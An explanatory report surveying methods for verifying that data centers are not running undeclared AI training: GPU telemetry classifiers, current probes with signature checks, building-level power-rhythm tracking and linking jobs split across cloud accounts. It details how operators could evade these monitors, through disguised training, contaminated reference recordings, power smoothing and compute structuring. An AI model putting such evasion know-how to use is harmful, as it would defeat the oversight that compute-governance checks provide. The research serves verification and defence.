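A monitor who knew the token count could compare it with energy use. A company that sells access to a model by the token has this count in its billing records, and energy use far above what those tokens should need would be suspicious. But the count comes from the operator, who may be the one running the unauthorized workload.

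The deployed classifier's second stage discards absolute power levels, so it does not depend on the ratio either when it separates training from inference. Its success is better evidence that training has a recognizable pattern over time than that energy use can identify training.

Another possible physical signature is the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves to or from memory. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) used this ratio to sort jobs by whether computing speed or memory speed limited them. The ratio is much less useful for detecting training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt was among the closest matches because the model processes many tokens at once, as it does in training.

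The part of the physical argument that still holds is that a workload generally has to train more slowly to look less like training. Rahman and Tajdari consider the resulting losses unviable for the largest models. Gargiulo and Kulp found that four disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a run would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That delay could ruin a company racing its competitors, but a government determined to break a treaty might accept it.

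### Larger clusters and ordinary traffic

The largest test used eight GPUs in one server, whereas a run at the 2023 executive order's threshold would need tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. That is plausible given how well the classifier did on eight GPUs, but nobody has shown it with this method.

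A more serious gap is that the legitimate workloads in the data do not include inference for many simultaneous users, which is what a commercial chatbot does all day. The 3.06% false-alarm rate therefore comes from a mix of workloads quite unlike that of a busy data center, where the rate could be higher or lower.

The power patterns of legitimate workloads also change over time. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) reports cutting GPU energy use per token by up to 28% by lowering clock speeds, with little loss of speed. If operators adopt such methods to save money, their legitimate workloads will produce power patterns that are unlike the older recordings used to train a classifier.

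### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference workloads. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a program scores them (for example, by checking the answer to a mathematics problem), and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update is training, but generating the responses is inference and usually takes longer.

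The share of time spent writing responses depends on their length. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49% on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with long chains of reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model.

The readings from a monitor on each chip would depend on how the developer arranges the work. Sharma and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, the same GPUs alternate between writing and training. In the other two, separate groups of GPUs do each job, either waiting for each other at every update or working at the same time.

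Suppose the GPUs alternate between inference and training in ten-minute cycles, with inference taking 90% of each cycle. Even a classifier that made no errors would then label 18 of the 20 half-minute windows in a cycle as inference. The monitor could raise an alarm whenever at least two windows in 20 looked like training. But if the classifier mislabeled 3.06% of inference windows as training, at random, a workload that ran only inference would also trigger the alarm in about one ten-minute period out of eight.

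When training and response generation run on separate groups of chips, most of the chips might never do any training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster with a small group of training machines and a larger group that only generated responses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes the generation stage for Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, as functionally identical to large-scale inference. A classifier that correctly labeled each of those chips as running inference would miss that they were part of a training project.

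Olmo 3's training GPUs also drew less power than the GPUs generating responses. They drew 130–220 W each, compared with about 600 W, because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses. An inspector who expected training to draw more power would have misidentified which GPUs were training.

There is little evidence on how well classifiers handle any of this. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the workloads they recorded. The closest test is a family of disguises in which Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with inference on the same GPU. Their classifier detected 87.3% of this family on average when the family was new to it. That result may carry over to GPUs that alternate between training and inference, although each phase could last much longer than a window. It doesn't apply to a GPU that only generates responses.

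Traffic between machines might be a better sign. In the Mellum 2 cluster, the training machines sent new weights to the writing machines after updates, and an ordinary chatbot does not need new weights so often. A monitor that could see these transfers, or a scheduler log that listed both groups under one job, could connect the writing machines to the few that train. This would be harder if developers borrowed GPUs that normally serve customers when demand was low, as *ROSE* (2026) proposes, because the same chips would write responses for customers at some times and for training at others.

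A rule based on a compute threshold also has to specify whether generating responses counts toward the total, since this could change the total for this stage by a factor of several. For Olmo 3, reinforcement learning of both kinds took 17% of the GPU-hours, excluding the separate generation of training data, so a monitor that missed all of it could still have detected most of the project. There would be far less to detect if a developer started from somebody else's finished model and did only the reinforcement learning.

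## Checking a chip's supply current against declared work

An operator could forge the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on, so a verifier may prefer to measure the current flowing into the chip. Two studies tried this in 2026 on an Nvidia H200, with a probe clamped around the card's power cable.

### How the probe works

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wound wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around the cable changes too and induces a small voltage in the coil. That voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so a circuit adds it up over time to recover the current's rises and falls, which the verifier's own equipment records. The operator can change what the chip does but cannot edit the readings without physical access to the probe.

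A steady current induces no voltage, and the probes in both studies respond only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second. They therefore cannot measure total energy, which Kimpson and colleagues found to be a weak limit on hidden computation anyway. The probes can instead provide evidence about the kind of work a chip is doing. They can follow even a training step that lasts a second, because the rapid fluctuations in current grow and shrink as the chip moves from one phase of the step to the next. Software can track this by measuring the strength of the fluctuations every few milliseconds or less, which produces a curve called the envelope.

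*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* contrasts two ways to interpret such signals. A verifier can collect examples of permitted and forbidden work on its own chips and train a classifier to tell them apart. Alternatively, inspectors can get temporary access to the operator's machines, record the permitted work there, and later flag anything that departs from the recordings. The second method should be harder to fool, because an evader has to make training look like one of a few particular workloads rather than just unlike training.

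### Learning to recognize training

To build a classifier, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly released language models, each with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training. These were full fine-tuning, which updates every weight; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights; and training that processes several batches before each update. They recorded each combination of model and task ten times, and did the same for 25 non-AI workloads, for a total of 930 five-second traces.

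Their detector uses two random forests in sequence, as Rahman and Tajdari's does. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal's power is divided among frequencies, and none depends on the absolute size of the current. The detector correctly classified 97% of traces from models it had not been trained on. Labeling every trace as training would have been correct for 55%.

The optimizer update appears in the envelope as a brief, mostly low-frequency dip that doesn't occur during inference. Detecting it doesn't require a very fast sensor. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

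They made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update, but a larger model with longer steps might go five seconds without one. Their inference traces covered only the processing of input text, not the token-by-token generation of output, which takes up much of a chatbot's running time.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and recorded 680 more traces:

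| Disguise | Detection with no disguises in the training data | Detection after training on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

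The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the speed losses are for the four models whose losses the paper lists. The classifier caught the disguise with the smallest loss, 28%, every time. Diluted LoRA was the only disguise that the classifier often missed when trained on the other three. It slowed training by at least a third, and it limits what a developer can teach the model because LoRA changes so few weights.

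In diluted LoRA the update occupies only about 1% of the recording, too little to shift features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip itself. It calculates

*d* = 1 − *e*₁/*e*₂

where *e*₁ is the lowest point of the smoothed envelope and *e*₂ is the envelope's median. A flat signal gives a *d* near 0, and diluted LoRA typically gave about 0.68. If *d* exceeds a threshold and the dip consists mainly of low frequencies, the rule relabels the trace from inference to training. The frequency condition keeps the rule from mistaking an idle moment for an update.

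The rule raised detection to at least 98%, but this figure is weaker evidence than the 99–100% for the other disguises. The other disguises were new to the classifier, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically for diluted LoRA. They also set its threshold so that it would add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some on recordings held back from that step.

### Recording the permitted work

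Kimpson tested the alternative, called a signature check, in November 2026. The declared work was running a language model, which could be processing prompts, generating replies or idle. The 23.4 hours of recordings also included undisguised training, disguised training and non-AI programs.

The detector is an isolation forest trained only on recordings of declared work. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly divides the recorded windows at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to separate from the rest than a typical one, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson then scored a separate set of declared recordings and set the threshold so that 5% of their windows scored above it.

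Although the detector was given no examples of training workloads, it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those from five kinds of disguised training. It has not been tested on diluted LoRA, the disguise Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, or on disguises adjusted in response to the detector.

Kimpson also ran the detector continuously, scoring a new five-second window every second and raising an alarm when three of the last five windows were flagged. On the test day, 192 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, interrupted the declared inference. The recording cut four short, and the detector caught all the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 bursts that began while an alarm was already on.

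The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The GPU spent less than half an hour writing replies and no time on work that consisted only of reading prompts. The monitor raised no alarms while the GPU was writing replies, but that period was so short that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU.

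An alarm means the work was undeclared, but that work need not be training. Non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

Kimpson also rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on the new recordings. The hardest case was a training run that shared the GPU with declared inference. The classifier trained without disguised workloads missed that run completely, while the one trained with them caught it but also labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The comparison was not fair, because the recording equipment differed and the rebuilt method reached only 91% accuracy on the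 original data. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

A third classifier, trained on recordings from the monitored GPU that included the declared work, also found all 188 bursts, but raised three false alarms while the model was generating replies. Much of the signature check's advantage may therefore come from having recordings of the declared work on that machine, which would also help a classifier.

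### Errors in the reference recording

An operator might declare reading, writing and idling when the inspectors have recorded only writing. Kimpson tested this case by leaving reading and idling out of both parts of the reference. The monitor still flagged every window of training that shared the GPU with inference, but it was also in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. That many false alarms would make the monitor useless, though the inspectors would notice them and could record the activities they had missed.

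The mistake is much harder to notice if the workload missing from the training data appears only in the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson trained the forest only on writing, then set the threshold on writing and idling together. The forest gave idling high scores because it had not been trained on it, and this raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It raised no alarms on declared work, so its false-alarm record was slightly better than the working monitor's.

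An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately by training a model while the inspectors record. Kimpson added 18 training windows (90 seconds) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, and detection of the hardest shared-GPU run fell to zero. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so once training makes up 5% of them, the threshold lies among the training scores. Fewer training windows are needed when the limit on false alarms is stricter, and four were enough with the threshold at the top 1%.

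Training workloads can also contaminate the recordings used to fit the forest. When they made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor no longer flagged any of a separate full fine-tuning run, because the forest had learned to classify such work as normal. The monitor still flagged all LoRA training.

Inspectors therefore need to know what the chip is running while they record. Temporary access to the operator's code would let them check, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests they might then have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. They could record the model working on harmless data, since its activity probably looks much the same whether the questions concern sports or cybersecurity. They would need access again whenever the operator introduced a workload with a new signature. Kimpson notes a similar difficulty in verifying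 nuclear warheads, where inspectors compare a weapon with a template and must first establish that the template is authentic.

Even an honestly made reference recording can be too narrow. In a rougher test, references made from about four minutes of a single session flagged 11% of reply writing from the rest of that session and 29% from other days. The main reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6% of reply writing on the test day.

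*ShadowScope* (2025), a framework for checking GPU programs against trusted recordings, identifies misalignment between the live signal and the recording as another source of false alarms, so it breaks the recording into short, repeatable pieces. Kimpson's method should be less sensitive to alignment because it compares summaries of five-second windows instead of matching signals moment by moment.

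### Testing the monitor with known training

A blinded monitor can raise as few alarms as a working one, so Kimpson recommends testing monitors on work known to be training and checking that they raise an alarm (a positive control). The working monitor flagged 100% of undisguised training, while the one blinded by the idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the problem.

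The same test would not have exposed the 18 contaminating windows. With those windows in the reference, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training but missed the hardest shared-GPU run. Ordinary training differs so much from declared work that it stays above the threshold even when the threshold is too high to catch better-disguised training. A useful control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training might.

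A verifier therefore still has to invent good disguises, which the signature check was supposed to avoid. A few difficult test cases may be enough, whereas a classifier needs many examples to learn from. But if an operator finds a disguise closer to the declared work than any of the test cases, the monitor could pass every test and still miss it. The margin was small even with a clean reference. The lowest score in the hardest run was 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. Resampling the recordings used to set the threshold raised it to as much as 0.641.

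### From one card to a data center

Each study used a single H200 accelerator. Kimpson's language model had 168 million weights, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B; Gargiulo and Kulp's models were more realistic. Neither study measured an accelerator working with others on the same model, as accelerators do in large training runs and often when serving large models.

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry results across nine GPU models give some reason to expect training patterns to carry over to other hardware. For the signature check, it matters more whether recordings from one H200 work for another. If they do, inspectors could record a few machines and monitor thousands, instead of supervising recordings of every card in a large cluster. Kimpson describes a hybrid proposed by Baker and colleagues, in which verifiers record permitted work on their own chips, but this also requires signatures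 to carry over from one chip to another.

How well the signature check works also depends on how many workloads are declared. It would work best at a treaty site where thousands of identical machines serve a few models, and much less well at a cloud provider, whose customers write their own programs. The check would also be unlikely to detect an unauthorized copy of a permitted model.

Physical access may be the largest obstacle. The H200 in these studies was a plug-in card with its own power cable, and the probe still missed the current that entered through the card's slot. Many accelerators in large clusters are mounted on a shared board, with no separate cable to clamp. A probe on the server's supply would measure several chips together, and neither study tried this.

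Monitoring each chip separately could take millions of sensors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that mass-producing monitoring equipment would take months to years but require little new technology. At Kimpson's sampling rate, each probe would produce about 35 GB of data a day, so the sensors would probably have to summarize their readings locally.

Both sides would also have to trust the sensors. An operator might fear that a sensor contained hidden spying equipment, and a verifier might fear that the operator had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest jointly examined designs, tamper-evident enclosures and inspections of a random sample of sensors. They add that using one sensor per rack would greatly reduce the number of sensors needed but make the errors larger.

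## Finding training runs in a data center's power draw

A verifier could measure the electricity entering a data center instead of fitting a sensor to every chip. One meter would cover thousands of accelerators, but it would show only their combined draw. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for such a meter and tested it on simulated data centers in October 2026. It found nearly every large training run that the operator had not disguised.

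### Why the rhythm survives in the total

The cadence of training iterations is visible at the building's power meter because the accelerators in a training run compute and pause together. The total fluctuation from *N* synchronized chips grows as *N*, whereas independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only roughly as √*N*. For 10,000 chips, the synchronized total is 10,000 times one chip's swing, compared with about 100 times if the chips fluctuate independently.

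In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) found signs of this on a small scale. They recorded the power draw of H100 servers ten times a second while fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion weights. As they spread the job over more servers, from 2 to 16, the standard deviation of its power draw rose linearly with the number of servers. It would have risen more slowly if the servers' fluctuations had been independent of each other. But the standard deviation covers the whole session, so it also includes slow changes that the servers share, such as a three-minute start-up. The team's profiles of entire facilities are simulated in one-minute steps, which are too coarse to show a one-second cycle.

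The best public evidence on a full-size run comes from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. The power fluctuated mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). A GPU could draw close to its rated maximum while computing and close to its idle power while communicating. In Kimpson and colleagues' test, the power draw of the simulated training drops by only about 30% on average, a figure that Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, took from earlier measurements. Some real runs may therefore be easier to detect than the simulated ones.

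Inference usually lacks this shared rhythm, so its power fluctuations spread over many frequencies. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not create the facility-scale electrical patterns that training does.

The rhythm of a training run's power draw also drifts whenever its slowest chip slows down. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements from production clusters in which such slowdowns cut a job's speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A detector looking for a sharp peak at one frequency will miss a run whose peak keeps moving.

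### Tracking the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where analysts also look for faint tones that slowly change pitch. The software cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.

For each frame, the software calculates a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power draw fluctuates at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart. The search covers 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which gives 23 frequencies, called bins.

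The software then measures how far each bin stands out from the others in its frame:

*L*(*k*, *j*) = ln[*S*(*k*, *j*)/*M*(*j*)]

Here *S*(*k*, *j*) is the strength of the fluctuation in bin *k* during frame *j*, and *M*(*j*) is the median strength across all 23 bins in that frame. A typical bin scores about 0, and a bin ten times as strong as the median scores 2.3. Because each bin is compared only with bins in the same frame, a general rise in the building's power draw does not register as a rhythm.

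The last step is to find the best path through the frames. A path picks one bin in each frame, and a good path stays on bins that stand out without jumping around. Its score is

*V* = (1/*N*) × max[Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − λ Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

where *N* is now the number of frames and *k*ⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame *j*. The first sum adds up how far the chosen bins stand out. The second counts how many bins the path moves between one frame and the next, and λ is the penalty for each bin moved, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. "Max" means that the software uses the path with the highest total. Dividing by *N* makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

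If the cadence shifts to the neighboring bin, the path loses one point by following it but gains that bin's higher score in every later frame. Following a burst of noise ten bins away would lose ten points on the way there and ten more on the way back, so the path stays where it is.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹, but the software keeps only 23 candidates at each frame, because the best path to any bin must extend the best path to some bin in the previous frame.

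Every recording has a best path, even if the recording contains only noise. In one example of simulated inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues chose that threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would score above it.

### Results when the operator does not hide

In the main test, one large workload used 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large workload as training or inference.

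The path tracker detected all the large training runs when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. A test for a single fixed frequency detected 98% when the cadence had no slow drift, but 59% when it drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test, which requires the cadence to stay exactly regular for the whole recording, never detected more than 3%.

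The comparison shows that the tracker can follow a drifting rhythm. It is much weaker evidence that real training and inference differ in this way, because Kimpson and colleagues built the rhythm into their simulated training and left it out of the simulated inference. They made the task harder by giving inference stronger fluctuations than training within the search band, but they wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against recordings from a working facility.

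The test also gives little evidence about whether the tracker could detect a small training job in a building full of inference. The tracker still raised alarms when the main run's share of the AI power fell to 20%, but other training and fine-tuning jobs made up the difference, and their own power rhythms could have set off the alarms. A thief using 100 of a cluster's 10,000 accelerators would be far harder to detect.

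### What the meter has to record

An ordinary power meter reports averages, and averaging can erase the rhythm. The fraction of a swing that survives is

*F* = |sin(π*f*τ)/(π*f*τ)|

where *f* is the frequency of the rhythm in hertz and τ is the averaging time in seconds. For a 1 Hz rhythm and a half-second average, *F* is sin(π/2)/(π/2), or about 0.64, so the meter keeps 64% of the swing. With a one-second average, *F* is 0. Every reading then covers exactly one full cycle, with the same mixture of high and low power, so the readings stay flat.

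In the simulation, the tracker detected 94% of training runs with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages. It needed at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% with only one.

Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes first. At that rate, a 1.3 Hz rhythm appears in the data as a false 0.7 Hz rhythm, which the tracker finds. Many instruments filter out fast changes to prevent such false rhythms. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

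The records that data centers already keep often don't meet these modest requirements. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators. A circuit in each rack's power supply produces a reading every tenth of a second. The power supply then averages the readings over a second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. The circuit measures quickly enough to capture a 1 Hz rhythm, but the logged values don't show it. The Brookhaven measurements by Latif and colleagues have only one value a minute.

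A verifier would want its own meter anyway, since the operator controls the existing ones. But operators may also need faster meters for their own use. Choukse and colleagues recommend that data centers continuously analyze the frequencies in their power draw, so that they can reduce the load before it damages the grid. A verifier's meter would take much the same measurement.

### Detection of a disguised run

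Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to hide from it. They tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and at 43 of those settings the detector flagged at least 95% of five-minute windows. They separately tested a variant of one disguise, and it was the most effective, hiding training in 73% of windows.

A large training run lasts for many windows, so a verifier can combine them. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculated *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run that scored at least as high. They converted this to

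*e* = 1/(2√*p*)

and multiplied the *e* values from successive windows, raising an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window that outscores 99% of the comparison windows has a *p* of 0.01 and multiplies the evidence by 5. An unremarkable window, with a *p* of 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7. Five windows in a row at 0.01 would trigger the alarm after 25 minutes.

The rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 1,000 no matter how long the monitoring lasts, if the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms. It might raise more in a real facility if some permitted job repeatedly produced high scores.

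With the strongest disguise, this rule caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. It would probably never have caught 25 of the 200 simulated runs, because the evidence in those runs did not grow on average.

The chips ran as fast with the disguise, but the model learned less from each piece of text. Disguised training of a model with 30 million weights needed 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result, and still needed 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings for each method separately. If the 93% figure also applied to the largest models, a 90-day run on a fixed number of chips would take about 174 days. That is a big assumption, because the largest models have thousands of times as many weights, and an operator might find a disguise that needs less extra compute.

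### Permitted loads with a similar rhythm

The tracker detects a steady rhythm, which other things in a data center besides training can produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts, a non-AI program that repeats a cycle, and an oscillating power controller. Three classifiers that had perfectly separated training from ordinary inference each labeled at least 97% of every load's recordings as training.

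Some permitted inference might have the same effect, so an inference-only site could trigger the alarm without breaking any rule. A company that evaluates a model on a large set of questions can process them in equal batches, pausing between batches to move data. A group of servers that only reads prompts might also settle into a regular cycle when demand is high.

Measuring the same power in more detail would not always solve this. One of the five simulated loads performs every step of training and then discards the update. It produces the same power trace as real training, so any detector that sees only the trace will flag both equally often. An operator hiding a training run has no reason to run such a load, but it shows that the verifier needs evidence besides the power trace to learn what a rhythmic load is doing.

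The hardware can also make power draw oscillate. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz caused by the card's power management. This oscillation should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on separate cards do not oscillate in step. Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of the frequencies their instruments produce and discard signals at those frequencies. A verifier could make a similar list for each data center, but would then be less able to detect training at the listed frequencies.

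If a rule permits some training, the tracker would detect the rhythm of both permitted fine-tuning jobs and forbidden runs. The rhythm does not show how much computation a job performs, so the verifier would have to estimate that from total energy, which gives only a loose limit on the amount.

### Runs with a slower cycle

The power swings of some large training runs may fall outside the search band, whose lower limit of 0.3 Hz corresponds to a cycle of about 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues report that swings can occur at least once a second or only once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for sustained swings of tens of megawatts. Uptime Institute describes large steps in power every few seconds.

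The verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.05 Hz, a cycle lasts 20 seconds, so the current 16-second frame would not contain a full cycle. A frame with 16 cycles, the number a current frame holds at 1 Hz, would last 320 seconds, longer than the five-minute recording. Detection would take longer, but the meter could be simpler, because a one-second average keeps about 94% of a swing's amplitude at 0.2 Hz.

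Kimpson and colleagues chose their band to fit the range of cadences in Ko and Zhu's model. Ko and Zhu based that range on reports linking AI data centers to grid oscillations near 1 Hz, because measurements from the newest data centers were not public. Recordings from a variety of large runs would show how often the cadence falls outside that range.

### Power smoothing

Operators have a reason unrelated to inspections to remove the rhythm. A data center load that rises and falls at a frequency where generators or long transmission lines naturally oscillate can amplify those oscillations and damage equipment. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites work that points toward grid-connection rules limiting the size and frequency of such swings.

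Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. Software can run extra calculations on a GPU during its pauses to keep its power draw up. Firmware can hold the GPU's draw above a set minimum. Batteries or capacitors in the rack can charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute. Storage saves the energy that the first two methods waste but requires more equipment.

All three are now in use or close to it:

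| Source | Smoothing method | Reported use or result |
|---|---|---|
| Choukse and colleagues | Minimum power setting built into Nvidia's GB200 | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the minimum set at 90% of rated power |
| Ardestani and colleagues | Software on a Meta training cluster spanning several buildings | Removed the training pulses from the power trace; slowed training by less than 3% |

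Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the company has adopted several approaches to smoothing power draw in its cloud, including software that it could install on existing machines. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that combine a power cap, energy storage and a way of keeping GPUs busy. These accounts show that some of the largest operators use smoothing and that it is built into hardware they buy. They do not show what share of data centers use smoothing, or how often those data centers switch it on.

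Price is unlikely to stop power buffering from spreading. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) used $3,500 worth of parts to build a rack storage unit that can buffer 10 kW, as they report in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*. At that price, parts for a 150 MW site would cost about $53 million, roughly 2% of the price of 83,000 accelerators at $30,000 each.

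The tracker can still detect training runs when the power swing is partly smoothed. When Kimpson and colleagues halved the swing at frequencies near the cadence, detection fell by no more than two percentage points. When they removed 90–100% of it at 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%. According to Choukse and colleagues, the GB200's built-in smoothing feature still lets each chip's draw vary by at least 20% of its rated power, so some of the swing could remain.

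Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which they acknowledge would hide the training rhythm from a meter at the building's entrance. The verifier could then put a meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still rises and falls, or meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm to keep the building's load flat.

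If the storage serves a whole building, one or two extra meters might be enough, but Choukse and colleagues conclude that the best place for it is inside each rack. Meta's racks hold 36 accelerators, so metering every rack in its 83,000-accelerator cluster would take about 2,300 meters. That is far fewer than one per chip, and a verifier could use even fewer by metering a random sample of racks.

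Moving the meter does not help if the smoothing happens on the GPU, as it does at Meta, because every meter outside the chip then records the steadier load. Some trace of the cadence might remain. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the tracker found every run even when they raised the power draw during the pauses. Nobody has reported running the tracker on a recording like Meta's, where the pulses are no longer visible, so it is unclear whether the method would work there.

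If inference does not cause these power swings, a verifier could also ask why an inference-only site needs smoothing equipment. Having the equipment would prove little, because Nvidia now builds it into racks that customers use for both training and inference. Knowing whether the operator has switched it on would be more informative, but the operator's own software controls that setting.

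## Linking workloads split across accounts and cloud providers

A classifier or a power meter covers one site, but a reporting threshold applies to a whole training run. A developer could stop a run, save the weights and resume under another account, or train copies of a model at two companies and combine them from time to time. Each piece could then fall below the threshold, even if a perfect classifier at each site labeled it as training. According to Ansari, classification also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training over several providers.

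Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank transactions to stay under a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue from a list of assumptions that two procedures would detect it. They did not test the procedures on any provider's records, so nobody knows the detection or false-alarm rates.

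### What the proposal assumes

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to run a leading training job.
- Each provider can record the hardware a job uses, how long it runs, and how much data it moves between machines and over the internet.
- Each provider verifies who its customers are, which is known as a know-your-customer check.
- Providers can report large jobs to each other or to a central body, with coded identifiers in place of customers' names.
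- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Based on the last assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to slow hidden training rather than make it impossible. They would count the method a success if it made training take an evader three years or more, because by then competitors would have moved ahead.

The assumption about records is the safest, since Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect most of them. Pooling the records is much harder, because a complete scheme would need rival governments to cooperate. Of the nine companies that Heim and colleagues named among the largest in computing in 2024, three are Chinese. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that develop AI in their own data centers, where there is no outside customer to identify.

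### How the procedures link jobs

The first procedure sorts jobs by three measurements: the most operations the rented hardware could have performed, the rate of operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. Each measurement has a threshold. If a job reaches all three, or the customer declares that it is training, the procedure labels it "training". A job that reaches only one or two is "potentially training", and the rest are "non-training".

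Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a single job when the reporting threshold for a run is 10^26. The threshold for a job has to be much lower because several jobs may add up to one run.

The second procedure adds up one customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combines both kinds. If any total reaches the reporting threshold, or any combined rate is too high, the customer is due for inspection.

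Suppose that a rule requires developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. Four jobs each use 30,000 H100s for 40 days at 34% utilization, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 operations per job:

| Job | Provider and account | Days | Link to the other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider A, first account | 1–40 | None yet |
| 2 | Provider A, second account | 41–80 | Same owner as job 1; starts when job 1 ends |
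| 3 | Provider B | 41–80 | Same owner; exchanges data with job 2 throughout |
| 4 | Provider B, another customer | 41–80 | No shared owner and no data exchanged |

If Provider A links its two accounts, it finds about 7 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold. Provider B sees only 3.5 × 10^25 from this customer. The combined total for jobs 1 to 3, which leaves out job 4, is about 1.06 × 10^26. If those three jobs were one run, the customer should have reported it.

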